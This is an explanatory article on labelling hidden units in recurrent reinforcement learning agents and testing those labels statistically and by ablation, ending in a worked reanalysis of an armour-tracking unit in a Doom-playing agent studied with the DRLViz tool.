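# Labelling Hidden Units in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Testing the Labels

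## What a hidden unit is and what a label claims about it

A hidden unit is one of the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Labelling a unit means stating, in words or in a logical formula, when that number is high or low, or what the network does with it. Researchers label units in reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to act in a game or another simulated world, mostly to find out what an agent has in memory. They ask, for example, whether anything inside the agent changes when it passes a locked door, and whether that change affects what it does later. This work is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Designers choose how a network learns but not what each unit comes to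 represent, so a label is a hypothesis made after training and can be wrong.

### Agents that see part of their world

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the image on a game's screen, and picks an action, such as turning left. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has received so far. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the policy is a function from the current state of the environment to an action. An episode runs from a starting position until the agent wins, loses or runs out of time. Training changes the network's weights so that the policy collects more reward over future steps. The reward for a good decision may arrive much later.

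A policy that uses only the current observation works when that observation shows everything that matters, but often it doesn't. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Pong, where a single frame shows the positions of the ball and paddles but not the ball's direction, and the right place for the paddle depends on that direction. The standard agent of the time took the last four frames as input, so it could not use information from earlier frames. Hausknecht and Stone instead gave their network one frame per step and a memory. Their agent still played well in a version of the game where they blanked the screen at random on half of the steps.

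In theory, the ideal memory for such tasks is the belief state, which gives the probability of every possible state of the world given all the observations and actions so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule for updating the belief state at each step and notes that it holds everything an optimal policy needs, but that computing it is intractable in general. A network with memory learns a substitute that takes less computation. A past event can affect what the agent does only if the current observation or the memory still carries some trace of it.

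### How one entry can hold a value

The usual form of memory is a recurrent neural network. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write its update as

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network carries to the next step. In an agent, x_t is the observation, usually after some layers of image processing, and the policy reads h_t to choose the action. A unit is one entry of this vector, and its activation is the value it takes at a given step. (The word "unit" also covers a neuron in a layer without memory. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, it means one channel, with a value at every position.)

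If f simply mixes the old vector with the new input and squashes the result, old information washes out quickly. Training makes matters worse. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, showed that the error signals that travel back through time to adjust the weights tend to shrink or blow up exponentially with the number of steps. Their remedy, the LSTM, adds a memory cell that copies its own value forward with a weight of exactly 1. An input gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, shuts out irrelevant inputs, and an output gate keeps the stored value from disturbing the rest of the network until it is of use. With this design they bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Later versions replaced the fixed weight with a forget gate, so that the network can also clear a cell:

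new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × candidate value

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of Cho and colleagues is simpler and has no separate cell. An update gate sets how much of each entry in the hidden state comes from its old value and how much from a candidate value. A reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state is used to compute the candidate. In the original paper, an update gate near 1 keeps the old value, but other authors use the opposite convention.

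If an LSTM's input gate stays shut and its forget gate stays at 0.99, about 5% of a stored value remains after 300 steps, compared with about 74% at 0.999. In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) give the general rule that, for a memory of about T steps, the forget gate should be near 1 − 1/T and the input gate near 1/T. They recommend these only as starting values, since a rare event may require an abrupt change. According to later analyses reviewed in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), too, the forget gate largely determines how long an LSTM retains information.

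Training does produce such settings. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured how often the gates of text-reading LSTMs were above 0.9 and found several forget gates that were above it almost all the time. That threshold is loose, because a gate at exactly 0.9 loses about two thirds of a value in ten steps. A cell that holds a value for hundreds of steps needs a gate much closer to 1.

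An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step: the cell values and the gated output that other layers read. A closed output gate can keep a stored value out of the output, so someone who records only the output may miss a unit that is storing a value. In a GRU, the stored value is also the output.

### Three claims a label can make

Suppose an agent moves through a maze with a locked door. The key lies in a side room, and the agent sees only what is in front of it. A researcher has noticed a unit whose activation seems to have something to do with the key. Several labels fit that impression, and they claim different things:

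- The present claim: the unit is active when the key is in view, and only then.
- The record claim: the unit registers that the key came into view earlier. Its value changes when the key first appears (the onset), stays changed while the agent is elsewhere (the hold) and goes back when the agent picks up the key (the reset).
- The use claim: the agent acts on the unit. At the locked door it turns back for the key because the unit is on, and it would go on exploring if the unit were off.

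The present claim is false if the unit is ever inactive while the key is in view, which makes the label too broad, or active when no key is in view, which makes it too narrow. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines the claim this way for language models, with "active" meaning an activation above zero. Zero is a less obvious dividing line for an entry of a GRU, which runs from −1 to 1. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), a study of a Doom-playing agent, counts values near either end as high activity and warns that the two signs may mean different things, so a label has to state which values it is about.

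Few units pass the strict test, so researchers report how often a label fails. Even labels that score well can fail often. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored highly under the original scoring method. On average, a neuron was active in 64% of the cases that matched its label, and the label was correct in 50% of the cases where the neuron was active.

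A unit that fits the record claim perfectly will fail the present claim, because it stays active long after the key has gone from view. The record claim is false if the unit switches on in episodes where the key never appeared, if it stays off after the key appeared, if an unrelated event reduces its activation while it should stay active, or if it does not reset when a new episode starts. If the software clears the whole hidden state at the start of each episode, the unit's return to zero is not evidence for the claim. Testing must also rule out the possibility that the unit tracks something else that lasts, such as the time since the episode began or the part of the maze the agent has reached.

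The best worked-out case of a record comes from a text network. In a sentence such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb must agree with "boys", not the nearer noun "car". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found two units among 1,300 that carry the subject's number across the gap, one for singular subjects and one for plural. They followed the gates word by word. At the subject, the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate lets the new value in. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate is almost shut. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. Other units also carried number, and the researchers trained a simple decoder to read the subject's number from them. When the two nouns differed in number, the decoder went from mostly right to reliably wrong around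 the second noun, because those units then carried the number of the latest noun. Before the second noun, a researcher could not have told from the units' activity that "number of the subject" was the wrong label.

Testing the use claim requires changing the unit and observing the effect, because a network may contain information that its output never depends on. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between encoded and used information. In the maze, the test is to force the unit to its "off" value in an episode where the agent has seen the key. If the agent still turns back at the door, the unit alone does not control the decision. Lakretz and colleagues ran an equivalent test by ablation, fixing one unit at zero. Ablating the plural unit reduced accuracy on the verb from 92% to 48%, about the level of guessing, in sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between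 the subject and the verb. Ablating the singular unit reduced accuracy from 87% to 54% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural. Each unit mattered only for its own kind of subject, which is much stronger evidence than a general loss of performance.

But the same ablations did little harm on easy sentences where the verb closely follows the subject, because other units could supply the subject's grammatical number. A null result in one situation does not show that the network never uses the unit, so a claim that the network uses a unit should specify the situation. Huang and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with the value it takes on a different input, and found no evidence that GPT-2 XL used the neurons they tested in the way the labels implied.

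### Where the practice comes from

Neuroscientists were giving meanings to single cells long before anyone did so for artificial networks. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) traces the idea to the 1960s, when Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell" that responds to the sight of one's grandmother and Konorski proposed something similar. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) gives evidence from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. It reports recordings from 993 units. In neuroscience, a unit is a neuron or a small cluster of neurons that one wire picks up. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One fired at seven photographs of the actress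 Jennifer Aniston, and another fired at pictures of Halle Berry and at her written name.

The researchers interpreted this cautiously, because they had shown each patient only around 90 pictures per session and eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things (a network unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic). Kubska and Kamiński recount that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so the better label was probably the series. Definitions have also become stricter. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, a "concept cell" must respond to both the picture and the written name, and only 86 of 314 picture-selective units did.

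The record claim also has a precedent in neuroscience. According to *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions*, Fuster and Alexander found cells in monkeys that stayed active through a delay in which the animal had to remember a cue. Kyzar, Kamiński and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* that some human concept cells also stay active for several seconds while a patient remembers a picture that is no longer on the screen.

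Karpathy and colleagues brought this kind of labelling to recurrent networks in 2015. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, then coloured the text according to the value of a single cell. One cell switched on inside quotation marks. Another started high on each new line and fell with each character, in effect measuring line length. The quotation cell held its value over about 230 characters, although training backpropagated errors over only 100. Barez and colleagues describe early work of this kind as largely manual, with qualitative findings. Karpathy and colleagues gave no error rate for their labels.

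Hausknecht and Stone labelled units in a game-playing agent in the same year. They looked at the screens on which three LSTM units of their Pong player were most active, and identified the events as the agent missing the ball, the ball bouncing off a paddle, and the ball bouncing off a wall. This procedure would not reveal a bounce during which the unit was inactive, and it does not test whether the agent used the unit.

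### Why agents are harder than text

A researcher studying a text network can write any test sentence. Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 for each condition and varied the two nouns independently, so they could tell whether a unit tracked the subject or just the latest noun. An agent's inputs, however, depend on its own actions. A well-trained maze agent walks to the key whenever it sees it, so "key in view", "walking forward" and "about to pick something up" nearly always occur together, and a unit that tracks one of them appears to track the others too. Telling them apart requires episodes in which the agent sees the key and does something else, which a good policy seldom produces. Hausknecht and Stone point out that the training data keep changing as the agent learns. Two agents with different policies will also produce different recordings of the same game, so there is no fixed dataset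 to return to.

The events of interest are also rare. In the Doom task of Jaunet and colleagues, an episode lasts up to 525 steps and contains at most four pick-ups. In a full-length episode, a unit that never activated would match the label "an item is being picked up" on more than 99% of steps.

The number of independent events, spread over different episodes, is a better measure of the evidence for a label than the number of steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If a flag unit (one that changes at an event and keeps its new value) switches on at step 200 and stays on until step 500, the recording has 300 steps that agree with the label but only one event. Anything else that changed permanently at around step 200 would fit the unit's activity almost as well.

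## Recording episodes and choosing units to examine

To label units, a researcher first records the trained agent playing a set of episodes with its weights fixed. The software saves what the network received, what it computed and what was happening in the game. The researcher then must search many values to find units worth labelling, since a memory of 128 units produces 67,200 values in one episode of 525 steps.

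### What to save at each step

The file format of Jaunet and colleagues is a good template. For each step of their Doom agent's episodes, it stores the image, the hidden state, the probability of each action and the action taken. It also stores ground-truth variables, which are facts about the game taken from the simulator: position, orientation, health, score, and the name and location of every object in view. An episode takes up about 30 megabytes, probably mostly images, since one image contains 21,504 numbers and one hidden state only 128. If the simulator is deterministic, the images can be recreated later from the random seed and the list of actions.

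Timing matters because many events last a single step. The game advances only after the agent acts, so a variable read after that belongs to the next step. Comparing it with the unit's activation from the step before could make a correct label for a one-step event seem wrong. The agent may also detect an event late. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied agents that cross virtual houses without sight and sense only their own movement. Such an agent can detect a collision only from its next reading, which shows that it moved less than expected, so the researchers compared the action at step t with the memory at step t + 1.

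Raw facts are more useful to record than summaries, because a researcher can later compute new variables from the raw facts. Suppose an item is in view from step 201 to step 230 of a 500-step episode, and a flag unit switches on at step 201 and stays on to the end. The unit's correlation with "item in view" is only 0.21, so a search could easily miss it, but its correlation with "item has been in view" is exactly 1.

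For an LSTM, the recording should include the cell values and the gates as well as the output. In *DynamicsExplorer*, He, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined a robot controller that tilts a circular maze until a ball rolls into the centre. Their tool shows only the output vector, and they list the missing cell values as a limitation. In *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019) recorded the gates of a similar controller, so they could measure how long a unit's output gate had been open before the unit began to contribute strongly to the action. The delay was sometimes more than 20 steps when the ball was near the centre, and 10 or fewer when it was further out.

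### Varying the episodes

If the key is always in the same room, a unit that registers the key and a unit that registers the room behave identically in every episode. Random layouts can separate them. In the Doom task, the simulator places the agent, walls and items at random at the start of each episode, and Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 such episodes. The agent sees the items in different orders across episodes, but it must always collect the green armour first, then the red armour, the health pack and the soul-sphere (a blue orb), because picking up an item out of turn kills it. "Has collected only the green armour" and "needs the red armour next" are therefore true on exactly the same steps, so random layouts cannot separate them.

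A planned grid of conditions can show which ones matter. He et al. combined 12 starting positions for the ball with 10 friction values, which made 120 episodes. The ball tended to roll past a gate when friction was low, as their expert expected. The expert was surprised that this happened mainly when the ball started at the top right. With a single starting position, they would have missed the failure or blamed it on friction alone.

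Behaviour is harder to vary than layout. The trained Doom agent always takes its most probable action. Drawing actions at random according to their probabilities gives more variety, and a researcher can add still more by steering the agent past the key by hand. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires such recordings to be coherent sequences that the agent could really experience, and to cover the range of its possible interactions with the environment. These requirements conflict, because the further a forced route departs from the agent's usual behaviour, the more likely the hidden state is to take values that never occur in normal play. A label that fails on such a route may still be correct for normal play, so the researcher should mark the forced steps in the log.

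### Sorting units by their activity

DRLViz, the tool that Jaunet and colleagues built, displays an episode as a heat map with one row per unit and one column per step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange and values near zero are grey. The rows start in the network's own order, which means nothing, and the user can sort them by four criteria, over the whole episode or a selected interval. With h(t, i) for the activation of unit i at step t, and n for the number of steps, the criteria are:

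- Activation: the sum of |h(t, i)| over all n steps.
- Change: the sum of |h(t+1, i) − h(t, i)| over the n − 1 pairs of neighbouring steps.
- Stable: 1 / change.
- Similar: |average of h(t, i) inside a chosen interval − average of h(t, i) outside it|.

As printed, the formula for "similar" has different unit indices in its two averages and stops both sums one step early. It also compares the interval with the whole episode, while the description beside it compares the interval with the rest of the episode. This doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every unit's score by the same factor. The name "similar" is misleading, since the highest-scoring units are those whose average differs most between the interval and the rest of the episode.

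Three invented units show how much the choice of criterion matters. An item comes into view at step 5 of an eight-step episode, and the chosen interval is steps 5 to 8.

| Unit | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–8 | Activation | Change | Stable | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 0.12 | 0 |
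| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.025 |

Unit A is the flag unit. "Activation" ranks the units C, B, A; "change" ranks them B, A, C; "stable" ranks them C, A, B; and "similar" ranks them A, C, B. Only "similar" puts the flag unit first, and only because the user chose the right interval. Over steps 5 to 8 alone, "stable" would also put A first, because A's value doesn't change during those steps, though a unit that never left zero would tie with it. Two of the three experts who tried DRLViz preferred "stable" for finding units that match a selected interval, and the third preferred "change". All three found what looked like flag units.

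None of the four criteria measures how the network uses a unit. In the ball-and-maze controller, each action's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a very active unit with a tiny weight contributes almost nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore ranked units by activation times weight for the chosen action. They set negative products to zero and divided each product by the total. For example, products of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 become shares of 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. At each step, fewer than 10% of the units supplied half of the total, and some units contributed only when the ball was in one ring or one small area of the maze. This measure misses any unit that acts only through the next hidden state. A flag unit that only opens another unit's gate 50 steps later could have a share of zero at every step.

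Another score based on actions ranked an important neuron far below the others. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong agent with only three active neurons in one layer. The researchers calculated each neuron's Fisher ratio, which compares how much its average value differs between actions with how much its value varies within each action. One neuron had a ratio of 0.014, against 0.72 and 0.80 for the other two, yet ablating it cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. The paper's explanation is that this neuron mainly helps predict future reward. But in the standard form of the training method, that prediction guides learning and doesn't choose the actions, so it wouldn't explain the drop in score. The neuron probably also affects the actions in combination with the other two, which scoring neurons one at a time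 would miss.

### Comparing activity with the game

Sorting finds unusual rows, but to label them the user must link them to what happens in the game. Below the heat map, DRLViz draws timelines that Jaunet and colleagues call derived metrics. These include the agent's health, whether an item is in view, the angle to that item, when the agent collects something, and how much the agent is turning. Another metric is the ambiguity of the decision, defined as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. (With five actions the variance cannot exceed 0.16, so this score must be rescaled for 0 to mean certainty.) The user drags a timeline over the heat map and looks for rows that change when the metric changes.

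In an example with an earlier agent, several units were active only when a health pack was in view, but they were inactive for five of the steps when it was. During those steps the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influence the network, did not highlight the pack. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the agent hadn't perceived it. That may be right, but it changes the label from "health pack in view" to "health pack perceived", and a researcher could excuse any missed step in the same way. The new label is testable only if "perceived" is defined independently of the unit, for example by a saliency threshold fixed in advance.

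DRLViz also has a t-SNE plot, which shows each step's hidden state as a dot and places similar hidden states close together. The user draws a line around a cluster, and the heat map then shows only those steps. All three experts rated this the most useful view. One selected a cluster and found it was one continuous stretch of an episode. Neighbouring steps usually have similar hidden states anyway, so a cluster that contains steps from several episodes is better evidence of a shared meaning.

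Wijmans and colleagues chose their units before plotting them. They trained a linear classifier to detect collisions from the agent's memory, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, and kept the 10 units out of 3,072 with the largest weights. Using only those 10, they could classify steps with 96% accuracy, compared with 98% using the whole memory. A t-SNE plot of the 10 units showed four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward moves without a collision and two for turns. The 10 units together clearly carry information about collisions, but these results don't yet provide a label for any one of them.

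### Pattern queries and artificial inputs

Once a researcher has noticed a pattern in one episode, the obvious next step is to look for it in the others. In DynamicsExplorer, the user selects a stretch of activity and the tool searches all the recorded episodes for similar ones. The same event may unfold faster in one episode than in another, so the search allows the pattern to stretch in time. For a pattern p and an episode q, it fills a table of costs:

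D(i, j) = |p_i − q_j| + the smallest of D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j) and D(i, j−1)

In the first row, D(1, j) is |p_1 − q_j|, so a match can begin at any step of the episode. A low value in the last row marks the end of a match.

The user can also start from the ball's path and look at the matching activations, which can show that a label is too broad, whereas searching by activity can show that it is too narrow. He and colleagues began with a stretch of four steps near one gate and searched on a single row of the heat map. Some matches had the ball in quite different places, and in one of those the agent was taking the same actions. They then searched on two other rows whose values differed between that match and the original, and got eight stretches with the same actions and the same ball position near the gate. They could not extend the result to the rest of the maze. Their tool applies principal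 component analysis before displaying anything, so each row shows a weighted mixture of the 256 units, and a label found this way describes that mixture rather than a single unit. The mixtures are ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for.

All these methods depend on what happened to occur in the recorded episodes. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, instead took single cells, with their weights, out of a trained LSTM and fed them two artificial signals. A signal that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through shows how far the cell's output moves and how long it takes to settle. A sine wave shows how strongly the cell follows a regular rise and fall. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on carbon dioxide levels, ablating cells with large responses did more damage than ablating the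 rest. In a network for protein structure, the responses predicted that all cells mattered about equally, and ablation confirmed it.

Hasani and colleagues did not test agents. In an agent, a cell that settles slowly would be a candidate for memory, but testing a cell on its own removes its input from the other units, and several units may hold a memory together. The jump signal also stays on, whereas a key soon passes out of view, so a short pulse would be a closer test for a flag unit. Either test produces a shortlist of unlabelled units.

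### Testing every unit against every variable

One of the DRLViz experts suggested sorting the units by how they respond when a chosen item comes into view. A more complete screen would compare every unit with every ground-truth variable and look at the strongest matches. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a similar screen on an agent that judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. The researchers tested whether each unit's activity changed with the share of dots moving together, separately for leftward and rightward motion. In the image-processing layers, 63.3% of units responded to both directions, 4.2% only to leftward motion, 7.5% only to rightward motion and 25.0% to neither. For the LSTM units, they used the change in activity after the motion began, which removes any activity already present. Since three quarters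 of the image-processing units responded to at least one direction, a screen may not rule out many units.

Comparing many units with many variables creates many chances for false matches. Researchers used 200 variables for a Capture the Flag agent. Comparing that many variables with 128 units gives 25,600 pairs. If an unrelated pair passes the test 1% of the time, about 256 pairs will pass by chance, an average of two per unit.

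The real rate of false matches is usually much higher than 1%, because standard tests treat every step as a separate piece of evidence, and two quantities that change slowly often rise together for a long stretch by chance. Twenty episodes of up to 525 steps give about 10,000 rows of data but at most 20 first sightings of the green armour. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, measured the effect of this mistake in neuroscience, where many studies had reported neurons that track how rewarding an action is. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. Slightly under 10% should have passed the usual test by chance, but 42% did. The test also picked out 42% of simulated neurons that did track the reward, so passing it was no evidence that a neuron tracked reward.

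Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then reanalysed real recordings with a test that avoids the problem and could not detect such neurons. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* argues that these neurons exist, but makes the same point about slow changes. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* explains that some of the drift in brain recordings comes from probe movement. An agent has no probes, but its units still change slowly because its gates are designed to carry old values forward.

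Chance matches become rare once a unit has to match in several episodes. Suppose each of 128 units jumps once per 525-step episode, at a random step. A window of ten steps either side of the first sighting covers 21 steps, or 4% of the episode, so about five units will jump inside it by chance. The expected number of units that do so in both of two episodes is 0.2, and in all of three it is below 0.01. If the researcher tries 200 different events, the expected number of chance matches after three episodes rises to 1.6, and a fourth episode brings it below 0.1. Four episodes with the events at different times are therefore more useful here than thousands of extra steps from one episode.

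### Guarding against chance matches

Shuffling whole episodes is a simple remedy for the dependence between steps. The researcher pairs the hidden states of episode 1 with the ground-truth variables of, for example, episode 7, does the same for the other episodes, and recalculates the correlation. This breaks any real link between a unit and the events of its own episode but preserves the slow drift. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* describes the same procedure for recording sessions, with 1,000 shuffles and all sessions cut to the same length. Cutting episodes this way is awkward for agents because it may remove the last items of a long episode.

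Shuffling also filters out units that merely count steps. If the agent tends to see the armour around step 100 in every episode, such a unit will match the shuffled variables almost as well as the real ones, so it will fail the test. But shuffling cannot separate "key in view" from "walking towards the key" if the two always occur together, and telling them apart requires more varied episodes.

The same shuffles can correct for the number of comparisons. The researcher can record the highest correlation among all 25,600 pairs in each shuffle, and accept a real correlation only if it exceeds that maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles. This keeps the chance of any false matches to about 5%. The traditional correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, would require far more than 1,000 shuffles, because 5% divided by 25,600 is about two in a million.

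For a shortlist, that may be stricter than necessary. A looser rule limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among those accepted. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied such a rule to 512 features from a small language model to find those related to whether a film review is positive. For each feature, the method creates an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the review. It keeps only features that are clearly more predictive than their twins. At a limit of 10%, it selected 129 features, so on average at most about 13 of them should be false. The rule doesn't limit missed matches, so this result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters carry no relevant signal. The guarantee also depends on how well a bell-shaped distribution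 describes the features.

Even a match that passes these tests may not result from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, warns that common interpretability methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. To check for this, a researcher can feed the recorded observations to an untrained copy of the agent and run the same screen. Some of the untrained copy's units will track "key in view" because the key changes the image, so only a better match in the trained agent is evidence that it learned something about keys.

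Before looking at the data, the researcher should also set aside some complete episodes for testing. Random steps are unsuitable, because each can nearly be predicted from the steps on either side. Jaunet and colleagues treat their experts' findings as hypotheses to test statistically outside the tool, and those tests need episodes that nobody has used to find the label. Eight episodes are too few, because a label that holds in all eight could still fail in up to 31% of episodes, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 episodes without a failure.

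## Revising a label by replay: the armour unit of a Doom-playing agent

To revise a label by replay, a researcher plays back recorded episodes, watches what the agent sees when the unit changes, and rewrites the label when an episode contradicts it. The three experts who tried DRLViz worked this way. One of them revised his label for one unit twice, and Jaunet and colleagues describe his steps in enough detail for a reader to check each label against each episode he mentioned.

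### The task and the study

Beeching, Wolf and colleagues designed the task to test, among other things, whether an agent can remember where it has seen objects (*Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*, 2019). In a small random maze, the agent earns 0.5 points for each item it collects in the right order: green armour, red armour, health pack, soul-sphere. Touching an item out of turn loses 0.25 points and ends the episode, and every time step subtracts 0.0001. A complete run earns almost 2 points, while an agent that walks into the red armour first finishes below zero. Until it has the green armour, the agent should avoid the red armour but would benefit from remembering where it is. The simulator allows 2,100 frames and the agent acts on every fourth, so the limit is 525 steps.

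The agent processes each image with three convolutional layers, passes the result to a GRU with 128 entries and computes the action probabilities from those entries. It learned by advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. Beeching and colleagues trained agents of this design on 200 million observations. On a scale where collecting every item scores about 1, the agents averaged 0.91 in the training mazes and 0.86 in new ones, but only 0.08 when the task had eight items instead of four. The agent in the DRLViz study may have been weaker, since it trained on 5 million frames according to Jaunet's thesis *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics* (2022), which retells the study.

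The three experts were researchers who build such agents. Each watched a ten-minute demonstration on a different Doom task, then spent 35 minutes exploring the 20 recorded episodes while thinking aloud. A questionnaire and a discussion followed.

Expert 1 had designed both the agent and the task, so he knew what a good player of this game has to remember. He also had reason to expect flag units. In another task from the same benchmark, a large coloured object indicates which items the agent should collect. Beeching and colleagues found that many entries of the hidden state switched on or off at step 21, when that object first came into view, and described them as "boolean flags". Jaunet and colleagues also call Expert 1 their main collaborator on the tool, but Jaunet writes in *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that none of the three experts took part in its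 design.

### The armour unit

Expert 3 began with the t-SNE plot, where he selected a cluster of similar hidden states. The cluster covered the time from the start of an episode until the green armour came into view. He took this to be the period in which the agent was looking for its first item. He then sorted the units by stability and noticed one that was negative (blue) until the green armour came into view and positive (orange) for the rest of the episode. He labelled it "has seen the green armour".

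He then looked at the same unit in other episodes. In one, here called episode B, the unit was near zero (grey) at the start. On replay he saw that the agent had no armour in view, whereas the original episode, A, had begun with the red armour in view. In episode C, the green armour was in view from the start and the unit was positive throughout. Expert 3 concluded that the unit encoded whether the agent had seen either the red or the green armour. But he noticed that the unit stayed positive after the agent had gathered the green armour, even with the red armour still in view, so he added that it also encoded whether the agent had gathered the green armour.

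The table compares the unit with the three statements he used.

| Episode | Situation | Unit | "Has seen the green armour" | "Has seen an armour" | "Has gathered the green armour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start, red armour in view | Negative | Off | On | Off |
| A | Green armour has come into view | Positive | On | On | Off until gathered |
| B | Start, no armour in view | Near zero | Off | Off | Off |
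| C | Green armour in view from the start | Positive | On | On | Off until gathered |
| Not specified | Green armour gathered, red armour in view | Positive | On | On | On |

Which label fits depends on what counts as "on". If "on" means positive, "has seen the green armour" is right in every row, and "has seen an armour" is too broad because it also holds at the start of episode A, where the unit is negative. If "on" means far from zero in either direction, "has seen an armour" is right in every row and "has seen the green armour" is too narrow. So episode B contradicted the original label only if "off" had to mean negative. The revised label fits only if we ignore the sign, but Expert 3 first became interested in the unit because its sign changed.

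The sign also affects the agent's behaviour, because its action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of the units' values. If this unit had a weight of 1 for turning left and 0 for going forward, changing its value from −0.9 to 0.9 would make turning left about six times as likely relative to going forward (e^1.8 ≈ 6). A label that doesn't distinguish the two values would group together conditions in which the agent may behave very differently.

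The addition about gathering doesn't improve the label. An agent almost always sees the green armour before gathering it, so "has seen an armour or has gathered the green armour" holds on practically the same steps as "has seen an armour". If both conditions must hold, the label reduces to "has gathered the green armour", which is wrong in episode C, where the unit was positive before the agent had gathered anything. The observation behind the addition still counts against two labels that Expert 3 didn't consider, "colour of the armour in view" and "colour of the armour seen most recently", because both predict a negative value when the agent is looking at the red armour.

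### A reading with three values

Another reading fits everything Expert 3 observed. The unit would be negative when the agent has seen the red armour but not the green, near zero when it has seen neither, and positive once it has seen the green. This would explain both of his sighting labels, since "has seen the green armour" describes only the unit's sign and "has seen an armour" describes only its distance from zero.

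Such a record would be useful, since an agent that has seen only the red armour has an obstacle to avoid and a place to come back to. But the fit is weak evidence, because the three episodes began in different situations and each of the three values comes directly from one of those beginnings. Only two observations could have contradicted the reading, and neither did. The unit turned positive in episode A when the green armour appeared, as in episode C, and it stayed positive afterwards.

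At least three other explanations remain:

- The near-zero value at the start of episode B may only be a starting value that nothing had changed yet. The test is whether the unit stays near zero while the agent explores for a long time without seeing an armour.
- The negative value may depend on the red armour being in view at that moment. In that case the unit would carry a record of the green armour but not of the red.
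- The unit may follow the agent's estimate of future reward, which A2C computes from the same memory. A view of the green armour is good news at the start, and a view of the red armour alone may be bad news. But the reward still to come falls from about 2 points to 0.5 as the agent collects items, so a unit that tracked it should decline. Expert 3 saw no change of sign, but a smaller decline could be hard to notice on a heat map.

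One further episode could separate most of these possibilities. Suppose it begins with no armour in view. The red armour is in view from step 40 to step 59, and nothing is in view from step 60 to step 99. The green armour appears at step 100. The readings predict:

| Reading | Steps 1–39 | Steps 40–59 | Steps 60–99 | From step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen the green armour | Not positive | Not positive | Not positive | Positive |
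| Has seen an armour | Near zero | Far from zero | Far from zero | Far from zero |
| Red armour in view now, or green armour seen earlier | Near zero | Negative | Near zero | Positive |
| Three-value record | Near zero | Negative | Negative | Positive |

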